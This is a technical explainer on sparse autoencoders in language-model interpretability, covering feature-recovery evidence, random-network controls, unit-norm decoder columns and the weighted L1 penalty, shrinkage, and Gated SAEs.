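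## Does the L1 autoencoder find real features?

Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check a dictionary against. Researchers have therefore tested the autoencoder on artificial data with known features and relied on indirect evidence for real models.

### Artificial data with known features

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture published the interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built a dataset of vectors that fits the superposition hypothesis by construction. They drew the true feature directions at random, with twice as many directions as the vectors had dimensions. To make each vector, they picked a few features to be active, gave each a random strength, and added up the weighted directions. To imitate real activations, they made some features much more common than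 others and made certain features tend to occur together.

They trained L1 autoencoders on the finished vectors alone and scored each dictionary by its mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) with the true directions:

```
MMCS = average over true directions g of [ max over latents i of cos(g, d_i) ]
```

A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true direction. Random directions would score far lower, since the closest of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given direction. But the score ignores extra columns, so a dictionary that also contained duplicates or meaningless directions could still score 1.

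With as many latents as true features, recovery was best when λ was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. A much higher λ left too few latents active. A much lower λ gave a small reconstruction error but poor recovery, so an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs accurately without finding the right directions. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as true features still recovered almost all the features.

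Larger dictionaries needed a larger λ, at least partly because the group had divided the penalty by the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each activation. Sharkey later called this choice "pretty silly". Because of this division, the range of 0.03 to 0.3 does not carry over to autoencoders with the usual loss.

Several people outside Conjecture replicated the toy result in 2023, and one group released its code because the original was proprietary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) also found a range of λ that gave near-perfect recovery, provided that the dictionary had enough latents. These experiments show that L1 training can find features when the data are sparse sums of fixed directions, but they can't show whether a language model's activations have that form.

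The first attempt on a language model was discouraging. On toy data, the Conjecture group had found signs of whether the dictionary size and λ were right that could be checked without knowing the true features. For example, latents began to die once the dictionary or λ became too large, and dictionaries of different sizes were most similar when the smaller one had the right number of latents. These signs were missing or faint on the MLP activations of a small six-layer transformer. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. The group took this as very weak evidence that the model, whose residual stream had 256 dimensions, had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

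A short follow-up in early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's *Minor sparse coding update*, was more encouraging. The group used a harder toy problem, with eight times as many features as dimensions, and a much smaller language model, with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. The plots for the two looked much more alike than before. Because the group had changed the model too, the comparison does not show how much of the earlier trouble came from short training. They also labelled 31 randomly chosen latents. One fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another on Greek letters. They marked six as definitely or possibly polysemantic, and one as possibly dead.

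### What the recovery theorems prove

An autoencoder can find the right directions and still return the wrong activations. This happens in the optimal solution that Cui and colleagues derived for their simplified autoencoder without an L1 penalty. The decoder columns are the true directions, so the MMCS would be 1.

In another of their examples, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, so they mostly cancel. The autoencoder reconstructs the input perfectly but returns strengths of 0.2 and 0 for these two features. A third feature, perpendicular to both, keeps its true strength of 0.5, so it looks like the strongest of the three when it is actually the weakest.

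Their other theorem, on exact recovery of very rare features, assumes that no two features have a positive dot product. If the autoencoder also has exactly as many latents as features, the correct solution is the only optimal one, apart from the order of the latents. The dot-product assumption is severe, because an n-dimensional space has room for at most 2n such directions, and the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had 8n latents. Cui and colleagues also simulated 200 features in 20 dimensions, which exceeds the 2n limit, and found that each latent responded to fewer features as the features became rarer.

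Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove the more positive result that a training algorithm can recover every feature direction. Much as in Conjecture's toy set-up, they assume that each activation vector is a sum of fixed directions with non-negative weights, only a limited number of which are above zero. The proof needs further conditions, partly because the same data can often be written as sparse sums over different dictionaries.

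But this guarantee is for a different training algorithm, which has no L1 penalty and instead adjusts each latent's encoder bias during training so that the latent fires sparsely without dying. Chen and colleagues believe this is the first recovery guarantee for any method of training a sparse autoencoder. If so, the L1 method had been in use for more than two years without one. The evidence about how well it recovers features in toy data therefore comes from experiments. The classical L1 theorems do not provide a guarantee, because they assume the dictionary is already known.

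### Interpretability scores on language models

On a real model, researchers can at least check whether a short description predicts when a latent fires. Cunningham and colleagues automated this check with a method from OpenAI. GPT-4 received five passages on which a latent fired strongly, with the activation on each token, and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activations on ten other passages, five on which the latent fired strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

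The group scored 150 latents per layer of the residual stream and did the same for directions from other methods:

- The individual coordinates of the residual stream, which play the role of neurons there.
- Random directions.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.
- Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible.

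The latents scored far higher than all of these in the early layers, but their advantage then shrank. At layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, the best of the alternatives, and in the final layer they showed hardly any improvement. ICA was also at a disadvantage because it converged slowly and the group ran it on only about 4 million activation vectors.

The result in late layers may be weak because the autoencoder works less well there or because the test is less suitable. Features near the output are often easiest to describe by the words they make more likely, and GPT-4 did not receive that information.

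Even the better scores were moderate. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, which are in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The two highest-scoring latents were for the number 5 and for words beginning with "w". The average score hardly changed with dictionary size, even when there were fewer latents than dimensions. Interpretable latents alone are therefore not evidence that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The trade-off between sparsity and accuracy also had no bend that would point to one correct decomposition.

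Cunningham and colleagues had mixed success in MLP layers, where latents can be compared with neurons. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but in the middle and later layers so many others were dead that the rest were sometimes too few to form an overcomplete dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues got clearer results on the MLP layer of their one-layer model. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. To avoid judging them only by their strongest examples, he rated examples from 412 separate activation ranges across 162 latents and neurons. He scored them out of 14, with higher scores when his description was specific and matched both the inputs and the effects on the model's output. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he typically could not even form a hypothesis about a neuron. The difference is large, but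 it comes from one rater who was also an author.

An automated test supported his finding. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a description of each latent or neuron and then predicted its activations on 60 short pieces of text. The predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. Both comparisons left out the dead and extremely rare latents, which made up 11% of the dictionary.

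To check whether the latents were reproducible, the group also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights, trained an autoencoder on it, and matched each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar one in the second. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons. So the latents are not just accidents of one training run. But both transformers were trained on the same corpus, so the matching latents could reflect regularities in the text that would appear in any network's activations.

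### The same scores on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so whatever an autoencoder finds in it must come from the text or from the network's architecture. Bricken and colleagues made such a network by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer, and trained an autoencoder on its activations. Human raters gave higher ratings to the latents from the trained model, but in the automated test the latents from the random model had the higher median score.

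The group traced this to latents that fire on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". These were more common in the random model and more consistent in firing on the same token even at their weakest activations. Such latents are trivial to describe, so their activations can be predicted very accurately. Among the other latents, the trained model's scored higher than the random model's, which scored about as poorly as polysemantic neurons. A high average score may therefore mean only that a dictionary contains many easily described latents.

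Heap and colleagues extended this comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the weights in several ways, trained autoencoders on the residual stream, and had a language model describe 100 latents from each. They scored each description by how well the model could use it alone to tell whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but random weights scored lower in the smallest. Measures of reconstruction quality were also often similar for trained and random weights.

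One control scored at about chance, as it should. In that control, the group gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

These main experiments used TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty and instead keep only the 32 largest latents. Heap and colleagues used L1 autoencoders only for their toy data and word vectors. The direct evidence about the L1 design is therefore the single control by Bricken and colleagues, on a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues cite that earlier work as showing that automated scores separate trained from random transformers, but this is not true of the activation-based scores, on which the random model scored higher.

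There is a simple reason why a random network can yield interpretable latents. If a vector is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives another sparse sum with the same strengths:

```
x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …    →    Wx = f_1 (W d_1) + f_2 (W d_2) + …
```

A random linear map changes the directions of the features but preserves their sparse structure. A transformer also has non-linear steps, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network could even make its inputs easier to describe sparsely. An autoencoder trained on a random transformer may therefore be correctly finding features of the text that are still present in the transformer's activations.

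Latents from trained models do differ from those from random models in ways that the average scores don't reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers of trained models but not of random models.

### Effects on the model's predictions

Tests of a latent's effect on the model's output are harder to pass by accident, because the autoencoder is trained without using the later layers. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude a description of each latent, based mostly on the inputs that activate it, and asked whether the latent would make particular tokens more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons. This automated test did separate the trained model from the random transformer, for which the median was 50%,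 the same as guessing.

The most detailed case in "Towards Monosemanticity" is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The latent doesn't detect all Arabic text. It doesn't fire on the common prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent fires instead. Later papers study a related failure called feature absorption. The researchers chose this latent because it was easy to check. They also used a one-layer model, where the MLP layer acts almost directly on the output, so effects are easier to trace than in a deep network.

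Cunningham and colleagues looked for causal effects in a deeper model, Pythia-410M. The task was to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is "Bob". They took a second version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the latent activations at layer 11 for both. Then they ran the model on the original sentence while changing a chosen set F of latents to their values from the second:

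```
x′ = x + sum over i in F of (f_i[Vanessa] − f_i[Bob]) d_i
```

If these latents represent the name, the model's prediction should move towards "Vanessa". The group added latents to F one at a time, using a search for those with the largest effect to choose the order. They measured how far the prediction still was from the model's prediction for the second sentence.

Changing a small number of latents moved the prediction further than changing the same number of PCA directions, and required a smaller overall edit to the activation vector. A dictionary trained with λ = 0 had no such advantage, so the result depends on the sparsity penalty and not just on having a wide hidden layer. However, dictionaries with a higher λ could not bring the prediction as close to the target, even with many latents changed, because the formula leaves any part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct as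 it was in the original sentence.

This experiment is good evidence that a small group of latents can carry information that the model uses. However, it covers only one kind of sentence and is not evidence about the thousands of other latents in the dictionary. Testing each latent for its own effect is still not routine, according to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026). To show that an autoencoder has recovered a known feature, researchers usually just check whether some decoder column has a high enough cosine similarity with that feature.

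The dictionaries also leave out information that the model uses. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss in their main run and 94.5% with their largest dictionary, which had 131,072 latents, but they expected each further gain to take more and more latents. In Pythia-70M, a multi-layer model, substituting the reconstructions from Cunningham and colleagues' layer 2 dictionary raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Even if every latent in that dictionary corresponded to a real feature, the dictionary would give an incomplete account of the layer.

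## Why must the decoder columns have unit length?

The L1 penalty depends on the size of the activations, but the decoder multiplies each activation by a column. A small activation with a long column can therefore add as much to the reconstruction as a large activation with a short column. Unless the column lengths are constrained, training can lower the penalty without making the code any sparser.

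### The loophole

Take a latent with encoder row w_i, encoder bias b_i and decoder column d_i, and choose any number α greater than 1. Divide the row and the bias by α, and multiply the column by α. Because α is positive, dividing the input of a ReLU by α also divides its output by α:

```
new activation:     ReLU((w_i · x̄ + b_i) / α) = f_i / α
new contribution:   (f_i / α) × (α d_i) = f_i d_i
```

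The latent contributes the same vector as before, so every reconstruction stays the same. L0 stays the same too, because f_i/α is zero exactly when f_i is. But the latent's term in the L1 penalty is smaller by a factor of α.

The first input of the earlier worked example, with x̄ = (−1.2, −1.6) and λ = 0.1, activated only the third latent. Rescaling that latent gives:

| α | Encoder row | Bias | Decoder column | Activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
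|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 10 | (−0.06, −0.08) | −0.02 | (−6, −8) | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| 100 | (−0.006, −0.008) | −0.002 | (−60, −80) | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.0018 | 0.0418 |

Since α has no upper limit, rescaling all the latents can make the L1 penalty arbitrarily small. The lowest loss the autoencoder can approach is then the same as with λ = 0, and a wide autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction error by copying its input. This takes two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. With n = 512, the autoencoder needs 1,024 latents, and about 512 are active on any input. A large enough α makes the penalty on this useless code negligible.

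Even moderately long columns weaken the penalty. If a column has length c and its activation is f, its contribution has length cf, so the penalty λf is only λ/c per unit of contribution. The soft threshold derived earlier drops from λ/2 to λ/(2c). With λ = 0.4 and a column of length 10, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.02, so a match of 0.1, which contributed zero before, now contributes 0.08. Longer columns therefore have the same effect as a smaller λ, and L0 rises.

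Classical sparse coding has the same problem, because it also learns a dictionary and penalises the L1 norm of the codes. According to *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders Using Variance Regularization*, the usual remedy is to limit the length of each dictionary element. The paper instead proposes requiring each entry of the code to have at least a certain variance over a set of inputs, which prevents the codes from all shrinking toward zero.

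### Fixing each column at length one

Bricken et al. (2023) held every decoder column at length one, which rules out any α other than 1. This constraint removes redundant versions of the same autoencoder without restricting what it can compute. Any non-zero column can be rescaled to length one, and the output stays the same if the corresponding encoder weights and bias are scaled by the inverse factor.

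With unit-length columns, f_i is also the length of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction, so an activation of 3 means the same amount of movement in activation space for every latent. Without the constraint, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out, setting a latent to 1 in two different dictionaries need not be an equal intervention.

If the encoder rows had unit length instead, the autoencoder could still reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking its activations. A row could point almost perpendicular to the feature it detects, making its response tiny, and a long decoder column could then amplify that response. With unit decoder columns, the rows can safely have any length. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) treat the row's length as a separate "gain" and find that adjusting it is one way an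 autoencoder can accommodate overlap between latents that are active together.

In early 2024, researchers at Anthropic suggested a looser rule that limits each column's length to at most one. The penalty favors long columns, so useful latents should end up at the limit, while a short column may indicate an unproductive latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected the looser rule to have no systematic effect on performance, and they kept the exact constraint in their work on Gated SAEs because it was simpler.

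### Enforcing the constraint during training

The obvious method is to let the optimiser update the columns freely and then divide each one by its length. Bricken and colleagues did this first. They later switched to removing the part of the gradient parallel to the column before the update. If g is the gradient for column d_i, the optimiser receives

```
g − (g · d_i) d_i
```

which can turn the column but has no component along it. For plain gradient descent with small steps, the two methods give nearly the same result, because renormalising discards the change in length anyway.

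Adam bases each weight's step on past gradients as well as the current one. It divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If the code renormalises the columns only after the update, both averages are affected by the part of the gradient that changes a column's length, even though renormalisation undoes that change.

The gradient for a decoder column is −2f_i r, where r is the input minus its reconstruction. In the worked example, r = 0.2 d_3 and f_3 = 1.8, so the gradient is −0.72 d_3, or (0.432, 0.576). Plain gradient descent would therefore lengthen the column without changing its direction, and renormalising would then undo the change.

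Adam's first step has the same size in every coordinate, whatever the size of the gradient there. With a learning rate of 0.01, it moves the column from (−0.6, −0.8) to (−0.61, −0.81). Renormalising gives about (−0.602, −0.799), so the column has turned slightly even though the gradient lies along it. Removing the part of the gradient parallel to the column before the Adam step leaves a gradient of zero, so the column stays where it is.

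The pull towards longer columns also does not average out over training. At the exact L1 solution, shrinkage leaves the reconstruction short by λ/2 along each active column, so the component of the gradient parallel to the column is −λf_i d_i. Adam would keep receiving this component, and the renormalisation would keep cancelling its effect on length.

Bricken and colleagues found that removing the parallel part of the gradient produced a "small but real reduction in total loss", but gave no figure. They describe the evidence for their training modifications in general as intuition and anecdote, rather than rigorous tests that change one component at a time (ablations).

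Columns still need renormalising after each step. A step perpendicular to a column makes it slightly longer, and Adam's steps are not exactly perpendicular even when the gradients are. The AI Safety Foundation's library documentation, *Linear layer with unit norm weights*, attributes the drift from unit length to momentum, the influence of past gradients on the current step.

Recent papers still use different methods to keep the columns at unit length. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) removes the part of the gradient parallel to each column and also normalises the columns. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies a ReLU autoencoder to networks that solve differential equations, only renormalises them, after each Adam update. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) stores columns of any length and divides each by its length inside the decoder.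 The loss then does not depend on the stored length, so the gradient has no parallel part to remove.

### Weighting the penalty by column length

In April 2024, the interpretability team at Anthropic dropped the constraint and changed the penalty instead. The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its column:

```
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1‖d_1‖ + … + f_m‖d_m‖)
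```

Dividing f_i by α and multiplying d_i by α now leaves the penalty unchanged, because the two factors cancel. In the table's α = 10 row, the activation is 0.18 and the column has length 10, so the penalty is 0.1 × 0.18 × 10 = 0.18, the same as before rescaling. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) calls this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty. It adds up the lengths of the latents' contributions, which do not depend on how each contribution is split between activation and column.

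After training, one can convert the autoencoder into an equivalent one with unit columns, a step often called folding:

```
w_i′ = ‖d_i‖ w_i      b_i′ = ‖d_i‖ b_i      d_i′ = d_i / ‖d_i‖
```

The decoder bias stays the same. This is the rescaling from the loophole with α = 1/‖d_i‖, so it does not affect the reconstruction. The new activation is f_i‖d_i‖, which Anthropic treats as the latent's true activation. (If a column has length zero, the latent contributes nothing, and one can replace it with a latent that never fires and any unit column.)

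Folding also shows that the weighted penalty with free columns and the unit-length constraint give the same minimum loss for a given λ. An autoencoder with unit columns has the same loss under both objectives, because every weight is one, so freeing the columns cannot raise the minimum. It cannot lower the minimum either, because folding turns any autoencoder with free columns into one with unit columns and the same loss. Every optimum with free columns therefore folds into an optimum with unit columns.

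The April recipe also stopped subtracting the decoder bias from the input, but this does not affect the argument, because the encoder bias can compensate. Any benefit of the weighted penalty must therefore come from how training proceeds, which can still matter a great deal because the problem is non-convex. By the same argument, the new penalty does not remove shrinkage, which Anthropic still listed as something to improve.

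The weighted penalty does change how the decoder trains. The original L1 term has no direct effect on the decoder, because it contains only the activations. The weighted penalty adds λf_i d_i/‖d_i‖ to the gradient for each column, which pushes the column to become shorter. At the exact L1 solution, this cancels the reconstruction error's contribution of −λf_i d_i/‖d_i‖, so the column no longer tends to grow. In the worked example, where the best activation for λ = 0.1 was 1.95, the reconstruction error contributes −0.195 d_3 to the gradient and the penalty contributes +0.195 d_3. Adam can use the full gradient of the loss, without removing the component along each column or rescaling the columns after each step.

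A column's length also affects how fast its direction changes. The same small sideways step turns a column of length 0.1 about ten times as far as a column of length one. Anthropic suggested starting the columns at a length of about 0.1. At that length, the same learning rate would initially change their directions much faster than under the unit-length constraint.

### What the change achieved

Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, meaning that they didn't activate on any of 10 million samples. The team no longer needed to resample dead latents. With many latents, the 2023 set-up had often produced a higher loss or many dead or nearly identical latents. The new set-up worked with dictionaries of up to several million latents, and the loss kept falling as the dictionaries grew.

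The team believed the weighted penalty was the most important change, but they changed much else at the same time. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, raised λ gradually from zero at the beginning of training, and lowered the learning rate towards the end. They wrote that they had not ablated every decision, and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. They also judged changes mainly by the training loss, which they acknowledged was not their ultimate goal. The low number of dead latents is therefore evidence for the changes as a whole, and it is unclear how much the penalty alone contributed. The unit-length constraint also does not always produce dead latents. *PhysSAE* found none in 54 autoencoders trained with it, though on a very different kind of network.

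*Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives a more direct comparison using Gated SAEs, which determine whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. The paper compares two versions with about 131,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B. The original version used the L1 penalty with resampling and prevented an auxiliary term in the loss from updating the decoder. The other version used the weighted penalty without resampling and let the auxiliary term update the decoder.

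The two versions had similar sparsity–reconstruction frontiers, but the new one avoided the problem of dead latents without resampling. With the original loss, around 40% of the latents at layer 20 were dead despite resampling, meaning they fired on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. This fits the argument that the weighted penalty makes training easier without creating better optima, but the auxiliary term also changed, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the penalty.

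Weighting by column length also helps with other penalties, since any penalty that depends on activation size has the same loophole. The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) replaces L1 with a tanh-based penalty, which levels off for large activations. It still multiplies each activation by the length of its column before applying the penalty, and rescales the trained autoencoder so that its columns have unit length.

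## Why does the penalty make activations too small, and can this be repaired afterwards?

The L1 penalty makes activations too small because its slope is the same at every positive value. In the one-latent problem solved earlier, the best activation is the latent's match with the input minus λ/2, or zero if the match is weaker than that, so strongly and weakly active latents lose the same amount. Tibshirani described this effect in the lasso in 1996. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) credits Wright and Sharkey (2024) with pointing it out in sparse autoencoders. Wright and Sharkey called it feature suppression, while most later papers call it shrinkage.

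### How much each activation loses

Suppose that an input contains a single feature of strength g, and that the dictionary contains its direction. The match is then g, so the learned activation is g − λ/2. If the squared error is averaged over the n coordinates instead of summed, the loss becomes

```
(g − f)²/n + λf     which is lowest at     f = g − λn/2
```

Wright and Sharkey used this version with λ = 0.002 and n = 512, so each activation should lose 0.002 × 512 / 2 = 0.512.

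| True strength g | Learned activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.488 | 51% |
| 5 | 4.488 | 10% |
| 20 | 19.488 | 2.6% |

The penalty sets weak activations to zero and reduces strong ones by only a small fraction. This hardly matters for checking whether a strong latent is on, but it matters more for comparing activation strengths, setting an alarm threshold on them, or putting the reconstruction back into the language model.

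How often the feature occurs makes no difference in this derivation. If the feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, the error and the penalty are both multiplied by p, so the minimum stays in the same place.

The loss does change when two active latents have overlapping directions. Let ρ be the cosine between their columns, and let e_1 and e_2 be the amounts by which their activations fall short. The reconstruction is then missing e_1 d_1 + e_2 d_2. At the minimum, raising either activation slightly must reduce the squared error exactly as fast as it raises the penalty. This requires the missing part to have a dot product of λ/2 with each active column:

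```
e_1 + ρ e_2 = λ/2
ρ e_1 + e_2 = λ/2        so        e_1 = e_2 = λ / (2(1 + ρ))
```

This is the two-latent case of a formula that Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, gives for any number of active predictors. (This is Ryan Tibshirani, not the Robert Tibshirani who introduced the lasso. His objective halves the squared error, so his λ corresponds to λ/2 here.)

With Wright and Sharkey's values, the activations of two latents shrink by 0.341 each if their columns have a cosine of 0.5, and by 1.024 each if the cosine is −0.5. The shrinkage is smaller when the columns point in similar directions because raising one activation also makes up part of the other's shortfall. When they point in partly opposite directions, raising one cancels part of the other. In the earlier example, d_1 = (1, 0) and d_3 = (−0.6, −0.8) had a cosine of −0.6 and λ was 0.1, so the formula gives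 a shrinkage of 0.125. This is why the exact L1 solution was 1.875 instead of 2.

Adding the same constant to every active latent can't undo shrinkage exactly, because the right correction for each latent depends on which others are active at the same time.

### Reconstruction lengths in Pythia-70M

Wright and Sharkey trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. They trained each one for six passes over 100 million tokens of web text, and the trained autoencoders averaged between 13 and 81 active latents per token. If activations are too small, reconstructions should be shorter than their inputs. In the first five layers, reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of their inputs, compared with 99.5% in the last layer.

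Some of this deficit would exist without any penalty because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, an imperfect reconstruction should be shorter than its input. Suppose that the input is (1, 0.5) and the only active latent points along (1, 0). The best activation is 1, which gives the reconstruction (1, 0). Its length is 1, or 89% of the input's length of 1.118. Wright and Sharkey's ratios are therefore consistent with shrinkage but don't measure it on their own. The change they found after removing the penalty is better evidence of shrinkage.

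### Retraining without the penalty

Wright and Sharkey placed a learned factor s_i between the encoder and the decoder, so that the decoder received s_i f_i instead of f_i. They then trained on the same 100 million tokens with no sparsity penalty, keeping most of the original weights frozen. The variants differed in what they trained alongside the factors:

- "Scale" trained only the factors.
- "Unrotated decoder" also trained the decoder bias.
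- "Decoder" also trained the decoder bias and the decoder columns.
- Three further variants trained some or all of the encoder. Two of them changed only its bias, one of these together with the decoder bias.

All three variants that changed the encoder made the codes far less sparse. Negative encoder biases keep weakly matching latents at zero. Without the penalty, nothing in the loss keeps those biases negative, and training can reduce the error by turning on more latents. The other variants could not affect which latents fired, so their L0 stayed the same.

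As a control, Wright and Sharkey continued training the original autoencoder with its original loss. The table gives averages over the six layers. The perplexity gap is the rise in perplexity when reconstructions replace the activation vectors.

| Variant | Reduction in squared error | Share of perplexity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss, continued | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scale | 6.0% | 15.6% |
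| Unrotated decoder | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

At layer 1, for example, the decoder variant lowered perplexity from 93.8 to 78.8. Most of these variants converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, so the repair needs little extra training. The repair also improved predictions more than you would expect from the drop in squared error.

The decoder variant raised the length ratios in the first five layers to between 92% and 98%, removing between 45% and 80% of the deficit. Wright and Sharkey suggest that missing features and encoder errors may account for the rest. However, the length ratio was a poor guide to how much error could be repaired. In the last layer, where the ratio was already 99.5%, the decoder variant still cut the squared error by 12%, as much as in any other layer. The variant could also change the columns' directions, but it changed them little, with an average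 cosine of 0.983 between old and new columns in the layer Wright and Sharkey examined.

Even the best variant left 91% of the squared error and three-quarters of the perplexity gap. One reason is that shrinkage subtracts a constant amount from activations, which multiplying by a factor can't properly correct. For example, if a latent's true strength is equally often 1 and 10, shrinkage turns these into 0.488 and 9.488. The factor that minimises the squared error is about 1.057, which gives 0.52 and 10.03. The strong activation is then almost right, but the weak one is still about half its true value. A feature that shrinkage has reduced to zero stays at zero whatever the factor.

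### An unexpected link with frequency

According to the single-feature derivation, the corrections should add the same amount back to strong and weak latents, and this amount should not depend on how often a latent fires. Wright and Sharkey checked both predictions on layer 5, after excluding latents that hardly ever fired.

The first prediction roughly held, since the correlation between the amount added back and the logarithm of activation strength was only −0.08. The second failed, because frequent latents needed larger corrections than rare ones. The correlation with the logarithm of firing frequency was 0.57, and it rose to 0.65 after controlling for strength. Wright and Sharkey concluded that the penalty mainly suppresses features with frequent but weak activations, but they did not identify why frequency had this effect. The derivation leaves out overlaps between latents, which change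 the size of the loss, but nobody has shown that overlaps explain this pattern.

A feature's frequency may also affect its activations through regression dilution, which does not involve the penalty. When a predictor in a linear regression contains noise, the fitted coefficient comes out too small. If the noise has as much variance as the signal, the coefficient is half what it should be. A latent's activation is noisy because other features with overlapping directions sometimes activate it by accident. These accidental activations make up a larger share of the total when the latent's own feature is rare, so Wright and Sharkey expected the effect to be largest for rare features. Retraining the decoder cannot remove this noise, because it enters in the encoder.

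### Gated SAEs

Instead of repairing a trained autoencoder, one can keep the penalty away from the activation strengths during training. The output of a ReLU encoder does two jobs, since it determines whether a latent is active and how strongly. Only the first needs a sparsity penalty. The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives the two jobs to separate parts of the encoder:

```
π_i = w_i · x̄ + b_i                          gate
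f_i = ReLU(c_i (w_i · x̄) + b′_i)   if π_i > 0
f_i = 0                            otherwise
```

Both parts use the same encoder row w_i. The magnitude has its own bias b′_i and positive scale c_i, so the design adds only two numbers per latent.

Suppose the encoder row equals the decoder column, with b_i = −0.2, c_i = 1 and b′_i = 0. For matches of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the gated encoder returns activations of 0, 0.5 and 2, while a standard encoder with a bias of −0.2 returns 0, 0.3 and 1.8. Both encoders set the activation for the weakest match to 0, but the gated encoder does not reduce the other two.

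The gate is harder to train because it is a step function, with a slope of zero almost everywhere. The reconstruction error therefore sends it no gradient. If the sparsity penalty were the gate's only source of gradients, training would simply switch every latent off. The loss has a third term to prevent this:

```
L = ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ Σ ReLU(π_i)  +  ‖x − x̂_gate‖²
```

Here x̂_gate is the decoder's reconstruction from ReLU(π_i) instead of f_i. The second and third terms together are the standard L1 loss, applied to the gate. They train the gate to detect features, and its outputs still shrink, but the final reconstruction uses only their signs. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken values don't influence the decoder's columns.

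In the discussion of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the post that announced the method, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues argued more generally that the L1 penalty introduces many biases besides shrinkage, and that it only needs to influence whether each latent is on or off.

### How well Gated SAEs perform

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with standard ones on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and on the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream at several layers of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A training step for a Gated SAE takes about 50% more computation because of the extra reconstruction, so they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs achieved better reconstruction at a given sparsity on GELU-1L, at every Pythia site tested, and at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites in Gemma.

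Two autoencoders from the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B show the size of the difference:

| | Standard L1 | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 196,608 | 131,072 |
| L0 | 27.8 | 12.3 |
| Loss recovered | 97.15% | 97.14% |
| Increase in prediction loss | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Bias measure γ | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The Gated SAE reached the same prediction loss with fewer than half as many active latents. Dead latents complicate the comparison at some other sites. In the pair above, 88% and 97% of the latents were alive, but in the residual stream at layer 27, at most about 3% of the standard autoencoders' latents were, so their poor results there are weak evidence about shrinkage.

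The last row of the table is a measure of shrinkage that avoids the problem with length ratios. γ is the number by which one should divide every reconstruction to minimise the squared error:

```
γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of (x̂ · x)
```

If every reconstruction is half its input, γ is 0.5. In the earlier example, where the input was (1, 0.5) and the reconstruction (1, 0), γ is 1, which is correct because nothing has shrunk. A reader, Sam Marks, pointed out that the group's original formula was wrong. The correction made little difference because the two formulas agree when there is no shrinkage.

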